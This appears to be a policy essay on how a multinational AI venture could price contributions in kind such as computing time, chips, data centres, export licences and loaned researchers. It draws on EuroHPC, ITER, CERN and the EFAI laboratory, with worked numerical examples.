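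Suppose a company spends €10 million on an approved project and receives €4 million from EuroHPC and €2 million from its own government. The company's contribution is the remaining €4 million. If EuroHPC did not subtract the grants, it would count its own grant as part of the company's contribution.

An independent auditor or a national audit authority must certify the costs, and EuroHPC can check the valuation method if it has doubts. This makes it difficult to claim credit for money that nobody spent. But an auditor can confirm that a supplier spent €80 million without asking whether it could have done the job for €50 million. Under an actual-cost rule, a cost overrun can increase a member's recorded contribution, whereas ITER gives its members no extra credit for overruns.

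For EuroHPC's largest supercomputers, the EU pays up to half of the total cost of buying and running each machine, and its share of the computing time is proportional to what it pays. If a machine costs €500 million over its lifetime and the EU pays €200 million, the EU gets 40% of the time. The country that hosts the machine, or the group of countries that share it, gets the remaining 60%. The members of such a group decide how to divide their part.

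The EU always holds half of the votes on the governing board. On general administration, the participating countries divide the other half equally. Some larger decisions, such as choosing where to put a machine, need a majority of EU countries that also represents most of their population. The countries' votes depend on what each has contributed to a particular supercomputer only when the board is deciding about buying and operating it.

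Those decisions need 75% of all votes, so the EU needs support from countries that hold at least half of the national votes. Suppose three countries contribute €60 million, €30 million and €10 million to a machine. The EU has 50 of the 100 votes, and the countries get 30, 15 and 5. The EU and the largest contributing country can together pass any of these decisions, and either can block them. The other two countries together hold a fifth of the votes but can never change the result.

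Contributions in kind count towards these votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. Similarly, EU company law usually requires a public company that issues shares in exchange for property instead of cash to have an independent expert value the property first. Otherwise a founder could hand over a patent worth €10 million, receive shares worth €30 million, and take the difference from the other shareholders. A promise to do work or provide services cannot count towards share capital. A joint AI venture that followed the same rule would give no equity for a promise to lend researchers, however valuable they were.

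### Money only: the AI gigafactories

In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* extended EuroHPC's work to AI gigafactories, facilities large enough to train and run very large AI models. A consortium, which will usually include companies, builds and operates each one. The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure or promise to buy computing time worth up to the same amount. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

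The EU and the participating countries receive computing time in proportion to what they pay towards the capital cost. For a gigafactory whose computing infrastructure costs €4 billion, the figures could be:

| Funder | Payment towards capital cost | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% |
| Participating countries | €680 million | 17% |
| Consortium | €2,640 million | 66% |

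These shares leave out electricity, repairs and staff. If running the gigafactory for five years cost another €2 billion, the EU and the participating countries would have paid just under 23% of the total and received 34% of the computing time. For the large supercomputers, by contrast, the EU's share of the time depends on its share of the total cost, including running costs. Neither rule is obviously wrong. A venture that adopts a contribution key has to decide which costs to count, and that decision can change a member's share by half.

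The new rules also largely avoid pricing contributions in kind. When the EuroHPC board votes on matters concerning a gigafactory's public oversight body, each country's votes depend on the money it has committed, with no mention of contributions in kind. A state that wants influence over a gigafactory therefore has to commit money. Countries may give EuroHPC extra computing time on their own machines, mainly for small companies and start-ups, but this does not count as a contribution in kind.

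Counting only money is simple and would rule out most of the tricks that members of a joint AI venture might try. But the EU can buy chips and hire builders on the open market, whereas a global venture might depend on things that cash cannot easily buy. Even under the gigafactory rules, someone has to set a price for computing time if the EU chooses to buy it, and €680 million buys twice as much at €2 per chip-hour as at €4.

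The Council of the European Union also gave public funders some protection that does not depend on how much they pay. Each gigafactory's public oversight body must approve any change in the facility's strategic purpose and any major change in its control. It must also approve agreements to give outsiders access if these might raise security concerns. A minority funder of a joint AI venture might value such a veto more than a few extra percentage points of equity.

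### A procedure for a joint AI venture

A joint AI venture that accepted contributions in kind would need a price book, an independent valuer, acceptance tests, a depreciation rule and a way to settle disputes, and its members could manipulate each of these.

The price book would list what the venture needs and set a credit for each item, preferably before anyone knew who would supply it. A state that hopes to build the data centres will argue for a high credit for them, and it will probably know more about the real costs than the other negotiators. Even if the credits are reasonable on average, members will volunteer for items they can supply for less than the credit and leave the rest to others.

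Competition would help with both problems. Suppose the book values the transformers at $70 million, and three states could supply them for $40 million, $55 million and $65 million. If the venture gives the work to whichever state accepts the smallest credit, the $40 million state will win by asking for just under $55 million. This fails if the bidders collude or if only one state can make the item.

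A joint AI project would also need to update the prices it assigns to contributions. ITER links its prices to consumer prices, which would suit concrete better than AI chips, because a member could wait for chips to become cheaper and still claim the original credit.

A valuer would price items that have no competing bids. EuroHPC lets contributors appoint the auditor who certifies their costs, so the auditor works for the party that benefits from a high figure. A joint venture would do better to choose the valuer itself and pay the fee from common funds.

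Sales within a government are harder to check. If a ministry pays $80 million to a state-owned company for transformers that cost the company $50 million to make, the invoice is genuine, but the state has paid the extra $30 million to itself. The valuer would have to examine the company's costs or ask outside firms what they would charge.

Acceptance tests would ensure that members earn credit only for equipment that works. A supplier that helps write the test might propose an hour at full power, even though the venture needs the equipment to run for years. It might also seek most of the credit at early milestones. If drawings and delivery carried 80% of the credit, a state would have most of its share before anyone switched the equipment on. The venture could hold back a large part of the credit until the equipment had worked for several months.

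The other members might also cheat, by denying a state credit it has earned. Under a contribution key, every credit that one state earns reduces everyone else's percentage, so a rival with influence over the inspectors has a reason to find faults. ITER's 45-day limit would prevent endless delay, but it would also let poor equipment through if the inspectors fell behind.

Without a depreciation rule, a state could contribute equipment from its old data centres and claim credit for the original price. The venture should therefore value used equipment on the day it arrives. Reducing the credit further as the equipment ages can be unfair. Suppose one state supplies chips worth $100 million, and another pays $100 million in cash, which the venture spends on identical chips. If the venture later halves the first state's credit because its chips have aged, that state will hold a third of the equity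 and the second state two-thirds, although they contributed the same thing. The venture should either leave both credits unchanged or reduce both.

An institution that takes over one of EuroHPC's large supercomputers must pay EuroHPC the machine's remaining value, so it benefits from a low estimate. For gigafactories, the consortium instead gives the EU computing time of the same value. This avoids a cash payment, but the two sides must still agree on what the old machines are worth.

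Some disagreements will remain. ITER's members must first try to settle theirs by consultation, and either side can then ask the chair of the council to mediate. Mediation should end within about three months, and the dispute goes further only if both sides agree on a procedure. EuroHPC's agreements with the institutions that host its machines give the EU's Court of Justice the final decision. A venture that included the United States and Japan would have no such court, so its treaty would need to provide for binding arbitration.

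The treaty could require each side to name a figure and make the arbitrator choose one of the two. Suppose a state claims $80 million for its transformers, the venture offers $50 million, and the arbitrator thinks they are worth $60 million. The venture's offer is closer, so the state is credited with $50 million. It would have won if it had claimed $65 million, so both sides have a reason to name moderate figures. Until the arbitrator decides, the state should vote only on the basis of the undisputed $50 million, so that it gains nothing by dragging out the case.

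A contributing state should have to keep delivering during a dispute over price. Otherwise, a state that controlled an essential component could stop the whole project until it got the price it wanted. A treaty can forbid this but may not prevent it, so the project would be safer with a second supplier.

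## Pricing chips and data centres

Computing time would be one of the most valuable entries in a venture's price book, and seven European governments may soon have to decide what it is worth. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. It will pool public computing power and private investment, with the European Commission taking part, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The founders have no profits to divide, but they can compare the governments' machines with the companies' money only by putting a price on an hour of computing.

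### The price of an hour

The governments will supply 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026). A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so about 11,400 chips running day and night could supply that many. The 100 million figure is provisional, because Le Fil IA uses software to summarise other outlets' articles and publishes the results without a human check. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, an average of €160 million a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

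If p is the price of a GPU-hour in euros, the governments' share of the annual total is:

public share = 100p / (100p + 160)

| Price of a GPU-hour | Public computing per year | Public share | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €100 million | 38% | 62% |
| €2 | €200 million | 56% | 44% |
| €3 | €300 million | 65% | 35% |

The two sides contribute equally at a price of €1.60. If EFAI were a company with votes in proportion to contributions, raising the price from €1.50 to €1.70 would shift the majority from the private partners to the governments, even though nobody had supplied more chips or money.

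EFAI's headline figure is more than €1 billion, but press reports don't make clear what it includes. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it initial funding. Le Fil IA lists it alongside the GPU-hours, which suggests the computing is extra. Paperjam's *IA* describes a €1 billion bet with more than €800 million of private contributions, which would leave roughly €200 million for everything else. If that €200 million were the value of five years of public computing, the public share would be only 20%, and each of the 500 million GPU-hours would be worth 40 cents. Commercial providers charge several times that, so the total probably either excludes most of the computing or counts only part of what it costs.

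Even the private €800 million may not all be cash. The American chip maker AMD is a founding industrial partner. *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026) describes the sum as a combination of budget and technology. Suppose that half of the €160 million a year were equipment valued at list price, and that it cost the companies half as much to make. If the laboratory credited the equipment at production cost, the private contribution would fall to €120 million a year and, at €2 per GPU-hour, the public share would rise from 56% to 62.5%.

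Announced totals can also far exceed firm commitments. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU advertised a €30 billion programme when it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, but only about €1 billion of that was committed. A venture that set shares by contribution would have to wait until the money or machines arrived before crediting anyone.

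EFAI's governments have not yet settled how much each will contribute, according to Paperjam. If they count contributions in hours, they will treat very different machines as equal. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer uses a version of Nvidia's A100 chip, which dates from 2020. Germany's JUPITER uses chips from the next generation, which can do roughly three times as many of the relevant calculations per second. If each country pledged 10 million hours on these machines, they would receive equal credit, even though Italy would be providing about 25% of the calculations and Germany 75%. Counting hours would also encourage governments to pledge their oldest machines and keep the newest for themselves.

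Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips running at once, often for weeks. Ten million chip-hours on one large machine would therefore be worth much more to researchers than the same number scattered over nights and weekends on several small ones.

### Ten thousand used chips

A government could also contribute the chips themselves. Suppose a state bought 10,000 chips two years ago for $30,000 each, which is in the range that buyers reportedly paid for Nvidia's H100. It now gives them to a venture whose other members have put in $700 million in cash. The state paid $300 million for the chips, but they are now two years old.

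An accountant would start from their book value, which is the purchase price less depreciation. The simplest method spreads the cost evenly over the years for which the owner expects to use the equipment:

book value = purchase price × (1 − age / useful life)

The chips have a book value of $180 million if their useful life is five years, and $100 million if it is three.

A valuer could instead estimate what the chips would earn if the state rented them out. If they have three years left and are busy 80% of the time, they will supply about 210 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $420 million, which is more than the state paid for them when they were new. But the rent also has to cover electricity, a building and staff. If those cost 80 cents an hour, the chips account for the other $1.20, or about $252 million in total.

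| Measure | Credit | State's share of the venture |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $300 million | 30.0% |
| Book value, five-year life | $180 million | 20.5% |
| Book value, three-year life | $100 million | 12.5% |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $420 million | 37.5% |
| Rent at $2 an hour, less running costs | $252 million | 26.5% |
| Rent at $1.20 an hour, less running costs | $84 million | 10.7% |

A venture that receives bare chips should not credit their former owner with the full rent, because the venture will pay for the electricity and the building. EFAI's governments have a better case for the full rent, as long as they run the machines and pay those bills.

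The last two rows of the table show how sensitive the chips' value is to rent. When rent falls by 40% and running costs stay the same, the chips lose two-thirds of their value. If rent fell below 80 cents, nobody would want to run the chips, even if they all still worked.

Rents for AI chips can change quickly. Amazon cut its standard price for machines with H100 chips by 44% in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised its advance-booking price for machines with the newer H200 chips by about 15%. A state that could choose the valuation date would pick one when computing was scarce. The venture could prevent this by using the average price over, say, the six months before delivery.

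Nobody knows how long AI chips will stay useful, and large owners disagree. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. For the batch in the example, the difference between five years and six is worth $20 million.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips last too long, when new models come out every two or three years. That month CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said that its A100s, a model then five years old, were fully booked, and that a batch of H100s had been rented to a new customer at 95% of the original price when a contract ended. CoreWeave has an interest in showing that chips last, but these rentals are better evidence of their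 useful life than an accounting assumption is.

Those bookings also came during a shortage. Once electricity rather than chips is the limit, an old chip uses power that a new one could use. A 100-megawatt data centre would produce far more with chips that do three times the work per watt. The old chips might then lose most of their value years before they wore out.

Book value is therefore a poor basis for credit, since the state can raise it by assuming a longer useful life. The purchase price is worse, because it ignores two years of ageing. Replacement cost on the delivery date is a better measure, and it can be checked against expected rent minus running costs.

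### Production costs and export controls

The price of a new chip is also far above the cost of making it. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after production costs, was about 75%. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to make. If the state in the example made its own chips, and the venture credited 10,000 new ones at production cost, the state's contribution would be valued at $75 million and its share would be 9.7% instead of 30%.

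The lower figure leaves out the years of research that went into the design, so it understates what the chip maker contributed. It also understates what the state gives up when customers are waiting for chips, because each chip supplied to the venture could have been sold to somebody else for $30,000. If the factory has spare capacity, supplying one more chip costs the country little more than $7,500.

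The chip maker's home country may also get some of its money back in tax. If the US government bought a chip for $30,000 and the company paid 21% tax on the $22,500 above its production cost, about $4,700 would return to the Treasury. The Dutch government would get nothing back if it bought the same chip. But the tax is a real saving for the United States only if the company could not have sold the chip to another customer, since that sale would have produced the same tax.

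Export controls complicate pricing further, because they can make the same chip cost more in one country than in another. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 in America but for $45,000 in a country where buyers need a licence and few get one. A government there spends $450 million on 10,000 chips and offers them to the venture, which could have bought them in America for $300 million. If contributions are measured by sacrifice, the government deserves credit for $450 million, but it has saved the venture only $300 million.

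A licence may also forbid the buyer to resell the chips or move them to another site. The government then cannot legally sell them, so their resale value is close to zero, although they cost a great deal and work as well as any others. If the licence does not allow the government to transfer them to the venture either, it can offer only computing time on them.

The venture could avoid most of these difficulties by using one price for each type of chip, wherever it came from. If most of the project's machines were in America, the American price would be the natural choice. But the venture would need to protect the single price from influence by the US government, which writes the export rules. If Washington tightened supply to its partners and the venture used their local prices, the American contribution would rise in value even if America supplied no more chips.

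### Land, electricity and permits

A data centre is harder to price than the chips inside it because much of its value depends on its location and on decisions by the host government. Land is the easiest part to price. If a state offers a disused military site, its credit should reflect what someone else would pay for the site, which may be very little in a remote area. Unless the state gives up the land permanently, it has contributed only the land's rental value, because it will still have the land when the venture ends.

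Buildings last much longer than chips, so reducing each state's credit as its equipment ages can shift ownership towards the state that supplied the building. Suppose State A supplies chips worth $1 billion that last five years, and State B supplies a building worth $500 million that lasts twenty. Their shares start at 67% and 33%. After four years, A's credit will have fallen to $200 million and B's to $400 million. A will then have 33% and B 67%, although neither has contributed anything more and the same rule applies to both. The venture would do better to fix each credit on the day of delivery and give new credit to whoever pays for the next set of chips.

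Cheap electricity can be worth tens of millions of dollars a year. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If the market price is $80 per megawatt-hour and the host charges $50, the venture saves about $26 million a year.

Whether the host has contributed $26 million depends on who bears the cost. If its treasury pays the power company the difference, the contribution is real. If the government orders the power company to charge less, other customers may be covering the difference through higher bills. If the electricity comes from a remote dam with no other buyers, the discount costs the host almost nothing, though the venture saves just as much. The dam's owner would then get full credit under a rule based on results but hardly any under a rule based on sacrifice.

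A grid connection often matters more than the land or the building. The host state could reasonably claim credit for the cost of new power lines and substations, less any part that also serves the surrounding area. It might also want credit for moving the venture to the front of the connection queue, but this would make a factory or housing estate wait longer for power.

Governments could make a similar claim for granting permits quickly. If chips worth $1 billion lose a fifth of their value each year, a host that issues its permits a year sooner could claim to have saved the venture $200 million by not leaving the chips in boxes. The true saving is probably smaller, because a sensible manager who expected a longer wait would have ordered the chips later. A government can also make a fast permit look more valuable by keeping its ordinary procedure slow.

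It would be safer to treat speed as a promise. The host would name a date when it joined and compensate the venture if it was late, for instance by losing part of its credit for the site. It would earn nothing extra for issuing a permit it could have issued anyway. If it saved time by skipping an environmental review, the burden would fall on the people living nearby.

Hosting has costs, but it also brings construction work, tax revenue and a local industry, so governments may compete for it. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen EU countries have signed the joint procurement agreement for the seven gigafactories, so most of them will probably not get one. When several countries want a site, the venture can have them bid for it, as with the transformers, and a country that expects large benefits might ask for no credit.

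### Given or lent

Finland will soon host LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer that EuroHPC and six countries are paying for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). If Finland pledged the whole machine to EFAI, it would be giving away computing time that others had bought. If each funder also claimed the time it had paid for as a contribution, EFAI would count the same hours twice. Hosting the machine gives Finland physical control of it, but Finland can claim as its contribution only its own share of the computing time and whatever it spends on hosting.

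A joint AI venture would find it harder to price a data centre that the host state paid for entirely and still controlled. Suppose a state supplies a data centre worth $500 million and the other members pay $1.5 billion in cash. If the venture credits the state with the full $500 million, as though it had given the data centre away, the state gets 25% of the equity. Three years later, the state withdraws and takes the data centre back. The data centre should last twenty years, so three years' use is worth $75 million. If the venture had counted only that amount, the state's share would have been just under 5%.

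The state has therefore lent the building. Like any lender, it deserves rent for the time the venture used it and compensation for damage. Its claim to residual ownership is weak because, unlike the members that paid cash, it has kept its asset and can let it to someone else if the venture fails.

A simple test is who would have the data centre if the host left the venture. If the venture could keep using it or sell it, the host has contributed the asset. If the data centre would go back to the host, the host has contributed only its use, and should earn credit year by year.

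A venture can own a data centre under the treaty and still be unable to enter it, because the host controls the police, the courts and the power supply. Chips that other members paid for could be trapped there too. This gives the host leverage over its partners, which benefits the host but adds nothing to the venture. Any credit for hosting should therefore cover the host's costs but not this leverage.

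The other members can limit the danger by spreading the machines over several countries and by requiring a host to forfeit its equity if it seizes equipment or cuts off access. For example, a host with a 10% share worth $5 billion would lose money by seizing chips worth $2 billion. But if the venture did badly and the share fell to $1 billion, the threat of forfeiture would no longer be enough. A government that wanted the models for its armed forces might seize the equipment even at a loss.

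### Chips that belong to companies

In some countries, private companies own most of the AI chips. If a company lends its chips to a venture, it has the first claim to the credit, because its shareholders and lenders, some of whom live abroad, paid for them. The government might also want credit, and could argue that its laws, universities and power grid made the company's success possible.

EFAI shows the problem with crediting a company's contribution to its home state. AMD is an American company, and the United States is not among the seven founding governments. If the laboratory credited AMD's contribution to the United States, the US government would get a share without having agreed to give anything.

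A government deserves credit for what it pays towards a company's chips. If a company supplies $300 million of chips that it bought with the help of a $60 million subsidy, the state should get credit for $60 million and the company for the other $240 million. EuroHPC similarly subtracts public grants from private contributions. Part-ownership works in much the same way. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, so it could reasonably claim credit for about a tenth of anything Intel gave.

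Suppose instead that a government orders its companies to hand over their chips. A defender of its claim could argue that governments also get most of their money by compulsion. If a state gets credit for contributing $300 million raised through taxes, the defender would say, it should get as much credit for contributing $300 million worth of chips taken from companies.

If a government compensates the companies whose chips it seizes, it should get full credit, because it has in effect bought the chips. Without compensation, the burden falls on a few firms and their shareholders. If foreigners own 40% of the shares, they bear up to 40% of the cost, but their own governments get no credit for the contribution. Corporation tax also falls partly on foreigners, so seizure differs from taxation only in degree, but the difference is large. Giving credit for chips seized without compensation would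 also reward governments for seizing them.

States need no credit for what they sell to a joint project at the usual price. Bull, the company building LUMI-AI, belongs to the French state, but it is being paid for the work. France contributes through Bull only if Bull charges less than it would charge other customers, and only the discount counts as its contribution.

### Credit for an export licence

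A licence to export chips is the least tangible thing a government could offer. Stan notes that the EU's planned gigafactories will depend on American chips, so they can be built only if the US government allows the exports. A joint venture outside the United States would be in the same position. Its data centres might stand empty without the licence, so the licence could be worth billions if it is priced by its value to the project.

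Recent American policy suggests a price for an export licence. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there in return for 25%. At that rate, a licence for $300 million of chips would cost $75 million, which the United States might claim as its contribution if it waived the fee for the venture.

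But waiving a fee counts as a contribution only if the government was entitled to charge it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is why lawyers questioned the arrangement with Nvidia and AMD. The moral objection to crediting a landlord for permission also applies, because the government that permits the sale is the one that had forbidden it. If governments earned equity by granting permission, they could raise their shares by banning exports just before the negotiations and lifting the ban afterwards.

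A defender could reply that if the United States restricts exports to keep chips away from hostile armies, it accepts a real risk when it allows some through. That is a fair point, and the venture should pay for precautions such as inspectors, tracking devices and secure buildings. If the United States pays for them itself, it should get credit for what it spends. For example, if the precautions cost $5 million for a $300 million shipment, Washington would get $5 million in credit for making the export safe, and the buyer of the chips would keep the credit for the $300 million.

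## Pricing researchers

A government can't hand over a researcher the way it hands over a chip it has bought. It can only ask her to work for the venture and pay her while she does. No test can show when she arrives how good her ideas will be, and she may resign a month later. Because she earns a salary for her work, it is also unclear what her government has added.

A joint AI venture could follow European company law and give no equity for a promise of work. Countries with good universities and few chips would probably object, since researchers may be the best thing they have to offer.

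### Ten people for one year

Suppose a state lends ten senior researchers from its public laboratories for a year, while the other members put in $100 million. The state pays each researcher $100,000, including pension contributions, so by the simplest measure it has contributed $1 million.

AI companies pay much more. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, US visa filings show base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for AI researchers at OpenAI, excluding shares and bonuses. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent even more per person in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that its 110 employees had an average salary of about £794,000, and that share awards and other benefits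 raised the average cost to £2.3 million, or roughly $3 million.

The venture could instead count what the state spent on educating the researchers. If the state spent $300,000 on each one from primary school to doctorate, and a career lasts forty years, each year a researcher works on the project would count as $7,500. Because the researchers will go home, crediting the full $300,000 would repeat the mistake of treating a borrowed data centre as a gift.

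| Measure | Credit for ten researchers | State's share of the venture |
|---|---|---|
| Public salary | $1 million | 1.0% |
| OpenAI's highest base salary for researchers | $6.9 million | 6.4% |
| Anthropic's average staff cost | $12 million | 10.7% |
| OpenAI's average staff cost in Britain | $30 million | 23.1% |
| Training cost, spread over a career | $75,000 | 0.1% |

The largest credit is 400 times the smallest. Even the three market figures differ by a factor of more than four, and none of them is quite right. OpenAI's British accounts cover sales staff as well as researchers, who get the highest pay, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the total pay is in OpenAI shares, so a fall in the company's value would shrink a government's contribution to a separate project.

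Market pay may also reflect something other than a researcher's output. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired the same person, and that the premium will shift when the bottleneck does. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, though its spokesman denied that anyone received one. At $100 million each, the ten researchers would be valued at $1 billion because two companies were competing to hire people like them.

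The more serious objection is that the state doesn't pay the market price. If one of the ten turned down $3 million from OpenAI to stay on a public salary of $100,000, valuing her work at the market price would count the $2.9 million she gave up as her government's contribution.

Training costs at least fall partly on the state, but they are a poor measure of what it got for the money. A country with cheap, excellent schools would earn less credit than one with expensive, mediocre ones. Public salaries are the easiest of the three to defend, since the treasury pays them and an auditor can check, but they vary enormously between countries.

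### Equal work at unequal pay

If two states each lend ten equally good researchers, but State A pays its researchers $200,000 a year and State B pays $40,000, a salary measure would credit State A with five times as much for the same work. This is Sen's point about barbers again, except that here the difference in pay would determine who owns the product.

One correction is to adjust for purchasing power, valuing a salary by what it buys at home. If prices in A are twice those in B, $40,000 in B buys as much as $80,000 in A. Another correction is to credit every researcher of the same grade at one rate, say $120,000.

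| Rule | A's credit | B's credit | Shares of the joint credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary paid | $2 million | $400,000 | 83% and 17% |
| Salary adjusted for prices | $2 million | $800,000 | 71% and 29% |
| Uniform rate | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | 50% and 50% |

The price adjustment removes only part of the gap, because B's researchers are poorer than A's even after allowing for cheaper rent and food. The adjustment also makes little sense if all twenty researchers move to the same campus, where they would face the same prices.

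The uniform rate fits the idea that equal contributions deserve equal credit. The United Nations reimburses governments at the same monthly rate for each peacekeeper, roughly $1,400 in recent years, whatever the soldier earns at home. This is probably partly why countries with low military pay, such as Nepal, Rwanda and Bangladesh, supply many of the troops. In the AI example, B would earn $3 of credit for every dollar it spent on researchers and A would earn 60 cents, so B would send people and A would prefer to send cash.

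A has given up more in dollars, but B may have lent ten of its fifty experts while A lent ten of its five thousand. In that case, the loss would hurt B's universities far more.

A sensible rate for a loaned researcher is what the venture pays people it hires directly for the same job, since each loan saves it that amount. The venture should also decide everyone's grade. If governments did, a ministry could promote junior staff just before lending them to get credit for a larger contribution.

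### How scientific projects count borrowed staff

Physicists have mostly avoided putting a price on each other's work. When institutes from dozens of countries built ATLAS and CMS, the two largest detectors at CERN, they valued each contribution by the cost of its materials and outside contracts, leaving out the salaries of their own physicists and engineers. Countries with high engineering salaries therefore got no extra credit for paying them.

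Now that the detectors are running, a country that sends more scientists gets a larger bill, because the funding agencies split many of the common running costs by how many of their scientists hold doctorates and can sign the papers. As at Intelsat, the heaviest users pay the most. Institutes also owe work on shifts and maintenance, which the experiments count in time rather than money, so a week's work from Bucharest counts as much as a week's work from Geneva.

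ITER's treaty lists seconded staff, people a member lends while still employing them, among contributions in kind. But lending an engineer, like supplying a component, does not raise a member's share. The European Commission also borrows officials from national governments. The home employer usually keeps paying the salary, the Commission pays an allowance, and the lending country gets no extra votes.

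An AI venture that gave equity for secondments would go further than any of these. It could borrow the physicists' unit and credit each month of work at the uniform rate, minus whatever the venture paid towards the salary. It should give credit only for work already done, even if a state promises five years of it, because researchers may leave early. According to 宁's figures, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years. Fast hiring explains part of Anthropic's figure, but a government could hardly guarantee that the researchers it seconded would stay longer.

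### Eighty-seven out of a hundred

So far the ten researchers have had one obvious government behind them, but many leading AI researchers have two or three. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a joint project among "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to reach the frontier alone. The paper found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that bridge powers could "call home" many of them.

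The word "or" matters a great deal here. A researcher from India who works in California is one of the 87, and so is a Texan who works in Toronto. The other 13 are people who both come from the United States or China and work in one of the two. Write O for the number who originate elsewhere, W for the number who work elsewhere, and B for the number who do both:

87 = O + W − B

Very different numbers fit this equation. If O were 80, W 40 and B 33, 40 of the researchers would be within easy reach of a bridge-power project. If O were 85, W 15 and B 13, nearly everyone would have to move. Also, not all of the 87 have ties to likely members, since "countries other than the United States and China" includes Russia and Iran.

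The list is only a rough guide to talent. It ranks Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" by citations, which favours people who have published for a long time over engineers whose companies keep their work secret.

Counting people by both origin and residence is reasonable in a recruitment plan, but it doesn't work for assigning credit. A French researcher in Montreal appears once among the 87, but France could claim her by origin and Canada by residence. If the venture credited both claims in full, 100 researchers would produce 200 credits. And if she worked in California instead, France could still claim her even if she had never worked for the venture.

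Abecassis and colleagues mention that members could contribute talent, as well as money, computing and data, and receive licensing rights and access in proportion to what they contribute. A venture that did this would have to say what each claimant had supplied.

The researcher supplies the work, and her salary pays her for it. If she accepts less than she could earn elsewhere because she believes in the project, she gives the difference to the venture, which could recognise the gift with a bonus or shares of her own. The state that employs her contributes whatever part of her salary the venture doesn't repay.

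The state where a researcher lives may have paid for her laboratory or subsidised her employer. OpenAI's British subsidiary, for instance, recorded £4.7 million from a research tax credit in 2025, about 4% of what it spent on research and development. Under the rule for subsidised chips, Britain could claim about 4% of anything that research added. But an employee on the average salary would have paid roughly £340,000 in income tax, so Britain had already gained a lot from the arrangement.

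### Compensation for people who leave

The state where a researcher grew up may have paid for her education, only for another country to benefit from it. In the early 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed that skilled people who moved from poor countries to rich ones pay an extra tax on their income, typically put at 10% for ten years. The money would go to poor countries, perhaps through the United Nations. He argued that the people left behind might lose from the departure, and that the emigrants gained enough to share some of it.

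An Indian-born researcher earning $1 million a year in California would pay $1 million in tax over the decade, more than three times the $300,000 assumed above for an education. The tax depends on what the emigrant gains, so it would be a poor measure of what India spent on her.

Critics doubted that rich countries could or would collect the tax. Bhagwati later pointed out that other countries could tax their citizens wherever they live, as the United States already does. A moral objection is harder to answer. In 1972 the Soviet Union demanded that educated emigrants, many of them Jews, repay the cost of their schooling before they left, and many people saw this as a ransom. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), the philosopher Michael Blake argues that governments have no right to treat their citizens' talents as a resource and demand a return on it. His co-author Gillian Brock defends limited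 taxes or periods of service, provided a reasonably just government needs them and students know the terms in advance.

Economists have also questioned how much the home country loses. Michel Beine, Frédéric Docquier and Hillel Rapoport found that the prospect of working abroad leads more people in poor countries to get an education, and some of them never leave. Countries with low rates of skilled emigration can gain overall, though those that lose many of their graduates usually don't. Emigrants also send money home, and some return with new skills.

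Even if Bhagwati was right, he was asking only for part of the emigrants' income. India would have received a tenth of an engineer's salary, but no share of the company she worked for. Compensation for losing her would not grow with the profits of a venture she joined, either. Her parents' taxes may also have paid for her schooling, and a government that owed its children an education can hardly charge them for it later. A venture that wanted to help countries of origin could fund their universities without having to trace where each researcher grew up.

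### When agents do more of the work

All these prices are based on the assumption that a year of research labour will be worth about as much next year as it is now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In October 2026, the company's AI agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

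These percentages cover tasks that people chose to delegate, so they don't mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on jobs of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

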